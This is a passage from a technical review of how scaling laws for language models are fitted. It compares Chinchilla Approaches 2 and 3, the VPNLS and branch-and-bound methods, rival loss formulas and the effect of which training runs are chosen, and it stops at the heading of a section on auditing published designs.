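Finding the five values is hard even with 240 runs. An appendix to *Skaling* (2026), a paper on the form of scaling laws, calls the task "surprisingly fragile" and gives several reasons. The coefficients A and B can be in the hundreds or thousands while the exponents are fractions, so a search step that suits one value is far too large or too small for another. The penalty is also very flat around its minimum, so search algorithms can stop before reaching it. And a change in one value can be offset by changes in others, as happened with E and B in the two Chinchilla fits.

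Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, measured the flatness on simulated runs without noise by calculating how sharply the squared error curves upward in different directions from the best fit. The sharpest curvature was about 350 billion times the gentlest. The steep directions mostly changed the exponents, and the flattest changed almost only A and B. A search can therefore settle the exponents quickly, improve very little after that, and stop with A and B still wrong, and both are used to calculate the recommended model size.

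The exponents are also uncertain, because a change in one can be offset by a change in its coefficient. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted the three-term formula to models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, separately for each of five optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. They then repeated the fits, leaving out one training configuration each time. For AdamW, the usual choice of optimizer, the coefficient A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, while its exponent α was 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The fitted curves stayed similar across the repeated fits.

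Such a small change in α can go with such a large one in A because the two offset each other in the term A/N^α. If α rises by 0.03, A has to grow by a factor of N^0.03 to keep the term the same. For a model with 270 million parameters, near the middle of the range, that factor is about 1.8. With the same adjustment, the term changes by only 7 percent for models ten times larger or smaller, and few studies cover a much wider range. Volkova and colleagues conclude that comparing optimizers by their separately fitted exponents is unreliable. They prefer to fit one set of exponents for AdamW and give every other optimizer only two adjustable factors.

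A better search helps with the flatness. *Skaling* compares a carefully tuned L-BFGS with CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples random candidates and then shifts its sampling towards the better ones. Both reach equally good fits, but L-BFGS needs the right starting points, restarts and scaling.

### What counts as a good match

Even if a search finds the best-fitting values, those values depend on how "best" is defined. Researchers can measure errors in the loss itself or in its logarithm, and they can square every error or limit the influence of large ones. Czech's team tried three definitions on the same 217 Chinchilla runs, all below 10^21 FLOPs. The last column shows the result of applying each set of fitted values to Gopher's budget.

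| What the fit minimizes | E | α | β | Exponent for the best model size | Best size at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the loss | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.567 | 124 billion |
| Error in the logarithm of the loss | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 112 billion |
| Huber penalty, which limits the influence of outliers | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 117 billion |

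Each of these choices is defensible. Squared error suits random variation that is about the same size at every loss, while fitting the logarithm of the loss suits variation proportional to the loss. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence that the spread of the leftover errors changes with compute in six real sets of runs, which mildly supports squared error. Mlodozeniec and Frei report, from experience rather than a systematic test, that fitting the logarithm predicts larger runs better.

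On these runs, the choice changes the recommended size by about a tenth. All three rows differ much more from the earlier refit's 72 billion, probably mostly because that refit used a different selection of runs.

### What a parabola gets wrong

Approach 2 avoids the search over five values by fitting a parabola to each isoFLOP curve and taking the parabola's lowest point as the best model size. Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have used it. Czech and colleagues showed that it gives wrong answers even when every loss is exact.

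The reason is the shape of the isoFLOP curve. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for that budget, so that w = 0 at the best size. A larger model leaves fewer tokens, and the three-term formula becomes

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw)

where P and Q are the parameter and data terms at the best size. The slopes of the two terms cancel there, so αP = βQ. Expanding the curve around that point gives

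L ≈ L_min + (αP/2)·[(α + β)·w² − (α² − β²)·w³/3]

A parabola can reproduce the w² part but not the w³ part, which makes one side of the valley steeper than the other. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster towards small models. A parabola has equally steep sides, so the closest one has its lowest point too far towards the flatter side, where the models are larger. With 15 sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 1/k to k times the best size, the shift in w is roughly

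0.11·(α − β)·(ln k)²

If the exponents are equal, the shift is zero and Approach 2 is exactly right. With the published Chinchilla exponents and model sizes from one eighth to eight times the optimum, Approach 2 recommends a model about 3 percent too large and a training text about 3 percent too short. An earlier web version of the study, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, reports the same error in a simulation. At 10^24 FLOPs, the true optimum was 4.04 trillion tokens and the parabolas gave 3.92 trillion. For a made-up law with α three times β, the token count was 14 percent too low.

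This shift is the same at every budget, so it moves the whole line of recommended sizes up or down without changing the exponent. But researchers don't know the best size in advance, so they have to guess where to centre the range of models they train. If the guess gets steadily worse as budgets grow, so does the error in the estimated best size, which tilts the line and changes the exponent. The error then grows the further anyone extrapolates. Czech's team found signs of this drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

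To put a price on this, they used Meta's runs for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. They recovered the data for the small runs from Meta's charts and fitted it with both approaches. Approach 2 gave a token count about 60 percent higher than Approach 3 did, and therefore a smaller model. They estimated that a developer who split compute according to Approach 3 would reach the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute. They value the difference at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming $2 per hour for an H100 chip that runs at half its peak speed.

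The parabola's shape accounts for little of that waste. The fitted exponents for Llama 3 are nearly equal, and in a simulation with those exponents, a narrow range of sizes and a strong drift in the centres, only 0.2 percent of the budget was wasted. Most of the gap came from particular features of Meta's runs. When the team removed points far to one side of a valley, and whole budgets where the valley was too shallow to locate, the two approaches nearly agreed. The 6.5 percent figure also depends on treating the Approach 3 law as true, and nobody trained a second model at the 405-billion-parameter scale to test which recommendation was better.

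### A smaller search

Czech's team recommends replacing the parabolas with a simpler version of Approach 3. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is a weighted sum of known quantities, so ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B in one step, and the computer has to search only over the two exponents. The team calls this variable projection with non-negative least squares, or VPNLS. A grid of 1,024 starting points covers 32 values of each exponent, but only four values of each parameter in a search over all five. In the example above, the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature fell from 350 billion to about 11.

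In a test with noisy simulated runs, very unequal exponents and badly centred ranges, the team fitted 9,216 sets of runs with each method and recorded the largest error in the model-size exponent:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716% |
| Approach 3 from one random starting point | 296% |
| Approach 3 as Hoffmann's team described it | 44% |
| VPNLS | 34% |

A carefully run Approach 3 thus does nearly as well as the new method, while a careless run is almost as bad as Approach 2's parabolas. Approach 2 was also less precise, with about eight times the variance under ideal conditions (equal exponents and perfect centring). The simulations favour the direct fits, because the simulated losses come from exactly the formula those methods assume.

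*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of estimating scaling laws, gives less support to the direct fit (Approach 3). The direct fit predicted losses better than a simple power law did, but its recommended model sizes were brittle because they depend on a precise ratio of coefficients that the runs barely determine. A power law fitted to the best sizes did well when the runs were designed to trace the compute-efficient frontier. Without such a design, the direct fit was the only workable option.

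When very different parameter values fit the runs almost equally well, VPNLS makes it much easier to find the best fit. But it doesn't narrow the range of values that fit well, so a little noise in the losses still determines which values fit best.

### How good is the best fit found?

Mlodozeniec and Frei studied whether the standard search finds the best fit and how much the near-optimal fits disagree. They judged each fit by its fitting loss, the average Huber penalty over all the runs in the fit. This loss measures how well a law matches the runs, not how good the language models are.

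A normal search returns the best fit it came across and gives no hint of how much better another could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei get that information from branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of possible values at once. They begin by rewriting the formula:

L = E + C₁·r₁^(s₁) + C₂·r₂^(s₂)

Here s₁ is the logarithm of a model's size relative to the smallest model in the set, and s₂ is the same for training tokens. C₁ and C₂ are the values of the two terms at the smallest model size and the smallest token count, and r₁ = e^(−α) and r₂ = e^(−β) set how fast the terms shrink. This is the same law in different coordinates, but now raising any of the five new values never lowers the predicted loss of any run.

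A box of possible values sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the five. The lower limits together give the smallest loss that any law in the box can predict for a run, and the upper limits give the largest. If that range is 2.40 to 2.45 and the measured loss is 2.50, every law in the box misses that run by at least 0.05. Converting these unavoidable misses into penalties and adding them up over all runs gives a floor for the fitting loss of every law in the box.

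The algorithm compares each floor with the best fit found so far. If the floor is higher, no values in the box can improve on that fit, so the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and computes a tighter floor for each half. It stops when the best fit is within a chosen distance of the lowest remaining floor. The fit is then certified, meaning that no other set of values in the original search region can beat it by more than that distance.

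Mlodozeniec and Frei applied this to four real sets of runs:

| Runs | Number | Largest budget in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's models trained on the DCLM web text | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, small runs only | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla, read from charts | 123 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3, read from charts | 133 | 1 × 10^22 |

They ran Approach 3 from 3,125 starting points, close to the original's 4,500. Its fitting loss exceeded the true minimum by 2 to 180 percent, depending on the set. More starting points usually helped, but not always. On the Llama 3 runs, a coarse grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125, because it contained different points and some happened to lead to a lower minimum. The procedure also averages the penalty and uses the software's default stopping rules. This resembles what went wrong for Hoffmann's team and may account for part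 of the excess loss.

### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Next, for each set of runs, they looked for other values that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit did. From these they picked the values that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest budget in the set, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The range between these two predictions is a prediction envelope. For the Chinchilla runs, 300 times the largest budget is 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, a little more than it took to train Chinchilla itself.

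Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic laws in the envelope differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The corresponding gaps in loss are less dramatic, because loss falls so slowly with compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, multiplying Chinchilla's compute budget by 14 lowers the loss by only about 0.06, roughly the difference between the two Chinchilla fits' predictions for Chinchilla itself. But a factor of 14 in cost matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to pay for a training run.

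These figures combine uncertainty from an incomplete search with ambiguity in the data. If the standard fit is far from the minimum, many laws will match the runs at least as well, some of them clearly better, and a more thorough search would rule out much of the envelope. Any remaining disagreement among the very best fits comes from the data, and no search can remove it. The real-data results don't show how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. Certifying an envelope for a five-value law this close to the minimum takes more computing than Mlodozeniec and Frei had available, so they found the extremes by ordinary search. That search may have missed more extreme laws that match equally well, so the true envelopes for the standard fits are at least as wide as reported.

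To isolate the ambiguity, they built a smaller example with ten simulated runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs and random errors of 2 percent. The law was L = E + A/C^α, where L is loss and C is compute. It had only three values to fit (E, A and α), few enough for the algorithm to certify every result. Two fits had fitting losses within 0.12 percent of each other, and the better one was certified to be within 0.02 percent of the minimum. At 300 times the largest budget, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Predictions from all fits with fitting losses within 1 percent of the minimum ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

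Poor optimization cannot explain that result. But Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the example to be ambiguous. They generated the losses from two power laws joined end to end, which the fitted formula cannot reproduce exactly, and they used only ten runs, far fewer than any of the real sets contain. The example shows that two nearly perfect fits can give very different forecasts. How often this happens with 100 real runs is an open question.

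The 1 percent threshold for calling laws "equally good" is a choice, and it treats the measured losses as exact. Each loss comes from a single training run, and another random start would have given a slightly different one. If the runs are noisy, laws somewhat outside the threshold may be just as believable, and if they are very precise, even a fit 1 percent worse may be doubtful. Prediction envelopes therefore differ from the statistical intervals that Besiroglu's team computed, which measure how much the best fit changes when the sample of runs changes.

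Of the four sets, only Delphi has held-out runs at the scale of the forecast, so researchers can check a forecast made from its small runs against them. If the forecast misses, the cause could be an unlucky choice among near-optimal values or a formula with the wrong shape.

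## Does the choice of formula matter?

Even a thorough search for the best-fitting constants cannot correct a formula that has the wrong form. Most of the laws so far use the additive form, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Several teams have proposed other forms, and each reports that its own predicts large runs better.

### When the gain from data depends on model size

In the additive form, D appears only in the term B/D^β, so going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for models of every size. If larger models gain more from the extra text, N and D are coupled, and no choice of the formula's five constants can reproduce that.

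Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, looked for coupling by training about 1,000 new models, using roughly 3 million hours on H100 chips. They published the results as the Farseer dataset. Later papers mostly reuse a grid of 404 runs with one recipe, covering 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The team compared runs of the same model size that differed by a factor of √2 in training text. Subtracting one loss from the other removes E and the size term, so under the additive form the difference should depend only on D, but it also depended on model size.

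*Skaling*, a paper by researchers at Meta, confirms this on the same runs without assuming any formula. The team fitted small curved surfaces to neighbouring runs and measured how the benefit of extra text changed with model size. Larger models mostly gain more from extra text, and the effect is weak but appears across the whole grid.

Under the additive fit in *Skaling*, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.19 at every model size. Under the paper's coupled fit, the loss falls by about 0.16 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.22 for one with 5 billion.

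### The rival formulas

Kaplan and colleagues already had a coupled formula in 2020:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

N_c and D_c are constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and data. The outer exponent couples model size and data, but it has to equal α_D, so the strength of the coupling cannot vary on its own.

The Skaling law, published in August 2026, puts a free outer exponent k on the two terms of the additive form:

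L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the additive form. If k is below 1, a given change in the sum in brackets affects the loss more when the sum is small. More text shrinks the sum, so the same reduction in the size term lowers the loss by more. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer runs and Meta's own grid. In 2025, Busbridge and colleagues had used the same formula in a law for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, but they did not study the coupling.

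The outer exponent k doesn't change the equation for the compute-optimal split, because the loss is lowest wherever the sum in brackets is lowest. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) proves that the exponent for the best model size stays the same when the loss is any increasing function of that sum. The recommended size can still change, because fitting with k gives different values of A, B, α and β.

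Li and colleagues went further and let the data exponent itself vary with model size. Their Farseer formula is

L = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

The functions U, B and A each have the form e^(a·N^c + b) with their own three constants, so there are nine values to fit. In the published fit, the data exponent A falls from about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to 0.31 for one with a billion. The bigger model still gains more from extra text because its data term is larger.

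*Practical Scaling Laws* (May 2026) addresses a different limitation. The additive form assumes that a model sees every token once, but developers short of text may train on it repeatedly. The new formula therefore separates D, the number of different tokens, from T, the total number processed:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so it needs no fitting. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀, whereas the loss predicted by the additive form grows without limit as the amount of data approaches zero. The three terms of h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting, in which a model learns its particular training text at the expense of its predictions on new text. Because the overfitting term grows with N, there is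 a best model size for a fixed collection of text, even with unlimited compute. Under the additive form, a larger model always has a lower loss.

The most general proposal comes from Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. Its building block is a power law that can bend. For a single input x, it is

b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/|f|)]^(−f)

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that bends into another straight line around x^c₁ = d, and f sets how sharp the bend is. With several inputs, the position of a bend in one can depend on the others. The full formula combines such blocks and can include learning rate, batch size and other settings besides N and D. The team chooses the number of bends by holding back some of the runs used for fitting.

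This much flexibility would not help with forecasting if it only let the curve fit noise. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared the formula with three simplified versions that can, in principle, fit the same curves. The full version extrapolated best on most tasks, which suggests that its structure helps. But in simulations without noise, they also found that the formula could predict the curve beyond a bend only if the fitted runs came close to that bend.

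### A test on 112 expensive runs

*Skaling* tests formulas in a way that resembles how developers use scaling laws. It divides Farseer runs into 14 series, each with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and holds out the eight highest-compute runs in each series, 112 in all. It then fits each formula once to all the remaining runs together and predicts the losses of the held-out runs.

For comparison, they fitted a separate power law in compute, L = E + A·C^a, to the low-compute runs of each series. DeepSeek has used this method. The table gives the mean percentage error in the loss.

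| Law | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Farseer | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Skaling | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate power law for each series | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The additive form's overall error was 3.9 times that of the Skaling law. The additive form did worst in the middle band, which the team treats as compute-optimal and where developers most need a forecast. At a loss of 2, an error of 3.47 percent is about 0.07 in loss, which is more than the refitted Chinchilla law predicts would be gained by using 14 times Chinchilla's compute.

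In that band, the separate power laws did slightly better than the Skaling law, though the difference is small compared with the variation between series. Each power law only has to fit one smooth curve. But all the runs on that curve have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the fit can't predict the effect of changing the ratio. A developer could fit curves at several ratios and compare them, but near the optimum the differences between ratios are often smaller than the prediction errors.

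### Does the ranking hold?

*Practical Scaling Laws* tests its new formula against rivals on nine sets of runs, five of them published language-model grids and four from the team's own smaller experiments. For each set, the team held out the runs that used the most compute in one test and the runs with the most data in another. The new formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests, and the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

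The formula's success is weaker evidence about overfitting than its design might suggest. In four of the five language-model grids, models saw each token only once, so T and D are equal and the overfitting term acts as a second data term. On the Chinchilla runs, this term supplied 64 percent of h at the centre of the grid. Its fitted exponent for model size was only 0.013, so it hardly depended on model size, and the better predictions probably came from a more flexible data curve.

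Three papers have tested formulas on the Farseer runs, each holding out a different set of runs. The errors below are mean percentage errors, except those from *Practical Scaling Laws*, which are root-mean-square errors converted to percentages.

| Paper | Runs held out | Additive | Farseer | Paper's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | runs outside the grid, up to 25.1 billion parameters | 2.68 | 0.50 | Farseer |
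| *Practical Scaling Laws* | most expensive tenth of the grid | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| *Skaling* | 112 expensive runs | 2.34 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| *Skaling* | largest models in the grid | 1.48 | 2.37 | 0.47 |
| *Skaling* | most training text for each model size | 1.98 | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| *Skaling* | seven runs outside the grid | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |

Each team's formula performs best in that team's own tests. The Farseer formula easily beats the additive form in the first three rows, loses to it in the next two and ties with it in the last. The Skaling law's lead nearly disappears on the seven runs outside the grid, which include the largest models.

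Part of the disagreement over the Farseer formula may come from how hard it is to fit. *Skaling* tried several search methods, including the original one, and could not get substantially better results. *Practical Scaling Laws* used its own search and found that the formula predicted the runs outside the grid far better than the additive form did.

The papers probably also use different measures of loss. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the published Farseer fit gives about 0.54 bits per character, while the Skaling fit gives a loss of about 1.08. At 100 billion tokens, the ratio of the two losses falls from 2.0 to 1.8, so a change of units cannot explain the gap.

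A set of runs on computer code shows the same instability. For *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Luo, Zheng and colleagues trained 117 models and then three more with larger budgets. At 150 tokens per parameter, the best of the three ratios they tried, the Farseer formula's prediction of the loss was off by 0.12 percent and the additive form's by 3.37 percent. *Skaling* reuses the 117 runs but holds out the largest models or the longest training runs. The additive form did better in both tests, with an error of 0.93 percent against Farseer's 1.01 percent on the largest models, and 0.60 percent against 3.74 percent on the longest runs. When the formulas were fitted only to the low-compute edges of the grid, Farseer extrapolated better than both the additive form and the Skaling law.

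On the Chinchilla runs, the Skaling law was hardly better than the additive form. Its error was higher for the largest model, 1.28 against 1.16 percent, and lower for the runs with the most text, 0.51 against 0.63 percent. On the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, the formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* had an error of 0.8 percent, against 2.3 percent for the additive form. Caballero and colleagues' formula had an error of 0.4 percent, against 1.7 percent for the additive form, on their own selection of runs. These results do not include a direct comparison of the three new formulas on the same held-out runs.

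The fitting method can matter as much as the formula. An appendix to *Skaling* describes a method that estimates E last. It takes pairs of runs in which one has at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. Subtracting their losses cancels E, so the other values can be fitted without it. This reduced the additive form's error on the seven runs outside the Farseer grid from 2.46 to 0.79 percent, below the Skaling law's 1.55 percent with the same method. But it raised the additive form's error on the runs with the most text from 1.98 to 2.61 percent.

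### Same runs, different advice

The formula also changes what a law implies about much larger models. On the Farseer runs, the irreducible loss is 0.45 in the additive fit and 0.03 in the Skaling fit. The Farseer formula makes it zero if U(N) keeps falling as models grow, and Luo and colleagues suggest that code models may therefore have no performance ceiling. *Skaling* is more cautious because a slowly falling term and a constant can look alike over the range of sizes trained so far. The runs therefore do not determine how much of the loss is irreducible.

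How to split compute between parameters and tokens is just as unsettled. Li and colleagues conclude from the Farseer runs that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. They cite the high ratios used for recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but this is weak support because developers also train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. *Skaling* finds that the best ratio falls with compute on the same runs, and two estimates that use no scaling formula agree. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 5,000 times the largest budget in those runs, the additive fit recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law and the formula-free estimates give 20 to 40.

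Accurate loss predictions cannot easily settle this, because the loss changes so little near the optimum. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, moving from 18 to 59 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget raises the loss by less than 0.2 percent, which is smaller than the average error of every formula in the test on 112 runs. Coupling also does not always lead to a lower optimal ratio as compute grows. On Meta's own grid, the Skaling law's optimal number of tokens per parameter is higher at larger budgets.

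## How does the choice of training runs change the law?

Two teams can use the same formula, fitting method and training recipe and still get different laws if they fit different runs. The law depends on how much compute the runs use and how each run divides it between parameters and tokens. It also depends on chance, since one unlucky run can shift the whole curve.

### The slope depends on where the runs are

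Some studies leave out the irreducible loss E and fit a plain power law, which is a straight line when loss and compute are both on logarithmic scales. If the loss has a floor, the slope of that line depends on the range of compute. Suppose the lowest loss at each budget is

L = E + K/C^γ

where K is a constant. The three-term formula takes this form when every run uses the compute-optimal split, and γ is then αβ/(α+β). The slope on logarithmic scales is the percentage by which the loss falls when compute rises by 1 percent. Differentiating gives

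slope = −(C/L)·(dL/dC) = γ·(K/C^γ)/L = γ·(L − E)/L

The apparent exponent is therefore γ multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. That share shrinks as compute grows, so the apparent exponent falls even though γ stays the same. With the refitted Chinchilla values, γ is 0.178 and E is 1.82:

| Compute in FLOPs | Loss from the formula | Share above the floor | Apparent exponent | Loss from a straight line drawn at 10^19 |
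|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 38% | 0.068 | 2.93 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 29% | 0.051 | 2.51 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 21% | 0.038 | 2.14 |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 11% | 0.019 | 1.57 |

At ten times the compute, the line is off by only 0.05, which a researcher could easily overlook. At 10,000 times the compute, it predicts a loss of 1.57, but if the formula is right, no model can have a loss below 1.82.

Because the slope falls, the same error in the loss also corresponds to a proportionally larger difference in compute at large scale. Under the same law, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 16 percent more compute at 10^19 FLOPs and about 75 percent more at 10^23.

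Adding a floor to the formula helps, but the floor then has to be estimated from the same runs. Runs over a narrow range determine the loss L and its slope fairly well, and the equation above gives γ = slope·L/(L − E), so a higher assumed floor E produces a higher exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on optimizers, gives an example in which changing the limits set for the floor moved the exponent from 0.048 to 0.074 on the same data. Even with a floor, a single power law predicted losses too low at small scales and too high at large ones. The paper switched to a formula with a steep part and a gradual part, which lowered the fitted floor from 1.042 to 0.106.

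### The frontier depends on which models are available

In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the points on their compute-efficient frontier. The slopes differed, so a projection from very small models would not match one from larger models. The team suggested that the best models at large budgets might be even smaller than they had recommended, and left the question to later work.

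The bend in the loss is weak evidence for that suggestion. A floor, E, bends the loss curve but leaves the best model sizes on a straight line, because E drops out of the equation for the compute-optimal split. The best sizes bend only if the exponents change with scale. Zhao and Ren show that this could happen if the size term is really a sum of several power laws, because the steepest ones fade first and the effective exponent drifts as models grow. The exponent of the data term can drift in the same way. On the Chinchilla runs, they used a low-compute pilot set to estimate an exponent of 0.67 for the best model size. Two corrections lowered it to 0.56 and 0.53, and reduced the extra loss from choosing the wrong split at high compute by up to 76 percent.

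The set of models can change the law even when the range of compute stays the same. Schram and colleagues fitted plain power laws to the frontiers of two sets, one with larger models and one with smaller, and got different lines. Their appendix is unclear about which set gave which line, because the text and the captions identify different panels as the one with the larger models.

The refitted Chinchilla law gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose a researcher can choose only from certain model sizes, picks the best one at 10^19 and at 10^21 FLOPs, and draws a straight line between the two losses:

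| Models available | Loss at 10^19 | Loss at 10^21 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 2.93 | 2.31 | 0.052 |
| 1 billion parameters or more | 3.06 | 2.31 | 0.061 |
| 300 million parameters or fewer | 2.93 | 2.47 | 0.037 |

Leaving small models out of the set makes the fitted line steeper, because the remaining models are too large for the smallest compute budget and the loss there is too high. The line becomes flatter if the set has no large models, since the remaining ones are too small to make full use of the largest budgets. All three exponents come from the same underlying law over the same range of compute.

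Schram and colleagues deal with this by fixing the compute range in advance and treating the law as a description of that range. This definition is sensible for a developer with a known budget, but it means an exponent is incomplete without the range and model sizes it came from.

### Why one ratio of tokens to parameters is not enough

Researchers often train every model in a set of runs at the same number of tokens per parameter, commonly 20. This is a reasonable way to train each model, but the runs cannot separate the effect of parameters from the effect of tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) works out how serious this problem is.

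The simplest case is one where the two exponents are equal. If every run has D = kN, with k the number of tokens per parameter, the three-term formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(kN)^α = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine only the sum A + B/k^α. Any pair of A and B that gives this sum fits them equally well, no matter how many runs there are or how precisely their losses are measured.

With α = β = 0.35 and 20 tokens per parameter, the pairs (A = 400, B = 1,000) and (A = 600, B = 429) both give a sum of about 750. The table compares them for a model with a billion parameters.

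| | A = 400, B = 1,000 | A = 600, B = 429 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above E at 20 tokens per parameter | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Loss above E at 2 tokens per parameter | 0.839 | 0.663 |
| Loss above E at 200 tokens per parameter | 0.394 | 0.472 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | 14 | 0.4 |

When the exponents are equal, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α). This works out to 14 tokens per parameter under one law and less than half a token under the other.

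In practice, the fitted exponents are rarely exactly equal, so the runs give some information for separating the two terms, but only through the difference between N^(−α) and N^(−β). With the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio between the terms changes by only 32 percent when models grow a hundredfold. With the refitted exponents, which differ by 0.018, it changes by 9 percent. The fit has to detect that small change in the losses while also estimating the exponents and the floor.

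Kricheli and colleagues measure the difficulty with a condition number. Its square root is the ratio of the uncertainty in the combination of A and B that the runs determine worst to the uncertainty in the one they determine best. For runs at a single ratio, they prove that the condition number grows as 1/(α − β)² as the exponents approach each other, so halving the gap between them quadruples it. With the 14 model sizes in their experiments and a single ratio between 1 and 20, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the worst-determined combination is roughly 30 to 100 times as uncertain as the best.

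The proof covers four formulas, including Kaplan's. Adding a term that couples model size and data makes the problem worse, because when the ratio of data to model size is fixed, that term is also nearly proportional to the other two. Fitting a coupled formula therefore requires more varied runs.

Runs at one ratio can still determine the combined coefficient, a single exponent and the floor. That is enough to forecast the loss of a larger model trained at the same ratio, but not to tell whether a different ratio would be better.

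### How much variety is enough?

Runs at a second ratio of tokens to parameters distinguish between laws that fit equally well at the first, provided the two ratios are far enough apart. The difference in k^(−β) between the ratios is what matters, where k is the number of tokens per parameter, and k^(−β) changes slowly when k is large. With β = 0.28, it falls from 0.43 at k = 20 to 0.28 at k = 100 and 0.19 at k = 400.

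For a fixed number of runs, Kricheli and colleagues recommend putting half at each of two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters and spacing the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. A design with ten runs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400 passes their test. Runs at ratios in between do little to separate A from B and can make it harder, because they leave fewer runs at the extremes. But only those runs can show whether the formula has the wrong shape between the extremes, so the team recommends adding a third ratio if the budget allows.

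One study tested the value of variety in training runs by training about 1,900 models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. One design used 12 ratios of training tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, and reached ratios of about 55. The two designs had similar numbers of runs. Four formulas were fitted to each design and used to predict the same held-out runs.

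The grid had the lower error in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156 against 0.237 for the narrow design. The narrow design matched the runs used for fitting more closely, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.953, so anyone choosing between the two by quality of fit would have picked the worse one.

The 1,500 comparisons are not fully independent. They come from 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, each fitted 30 times with different random starts, and the team trained only one model at each pair of N and D. The narrow design also required extrapolating further than the grid did. On held-out runs that continued the narrow design's band of ratios, the grid won 72 percent of the time, and on two of the five text collections the designs were about even.

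The two designs also led to very different recommendations. In one pair of fits on Wikipedia text, the model-size exponent was 0.36 for the narrow design and 0.68 for the grid, a wider gap than the one between Kaplan and Chinchilla. The grid's value is not reliable either, because its fit put the irreducible loss at zero, the lowest value allowed.

The advantage of varied runs largely disappeared on runs by other teams. Kricheli and colleagues compared narrow and varied subsets of equal size from ten public sets of runs. The varied subsets won 47 percent of the comparisons on the five sets with fully trained models, and 50 percent on all ten. The expected pattern did appear in a more detailed analysis of the five sets, where the narrow subset's relative error rose by 40 percent for each tenfold increase in the varied subset's advantage in coverage. On all ten sets, the increase was only 4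 percent, with an interval from −10 to 21 percent. Neither analysis showed a clear effect for models of about a billion parameters or more.

The team acknowledges that its experiment was limited to small models, one architecture, English text and one training recipe, and that it focused on pre-training loss. The result for a single ratio doesn't depend on any of these limits, because it follows from the algebra. It is still uncertain whether a full grid predicts large models better than a moderately narrow set.

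### An audit of published designs

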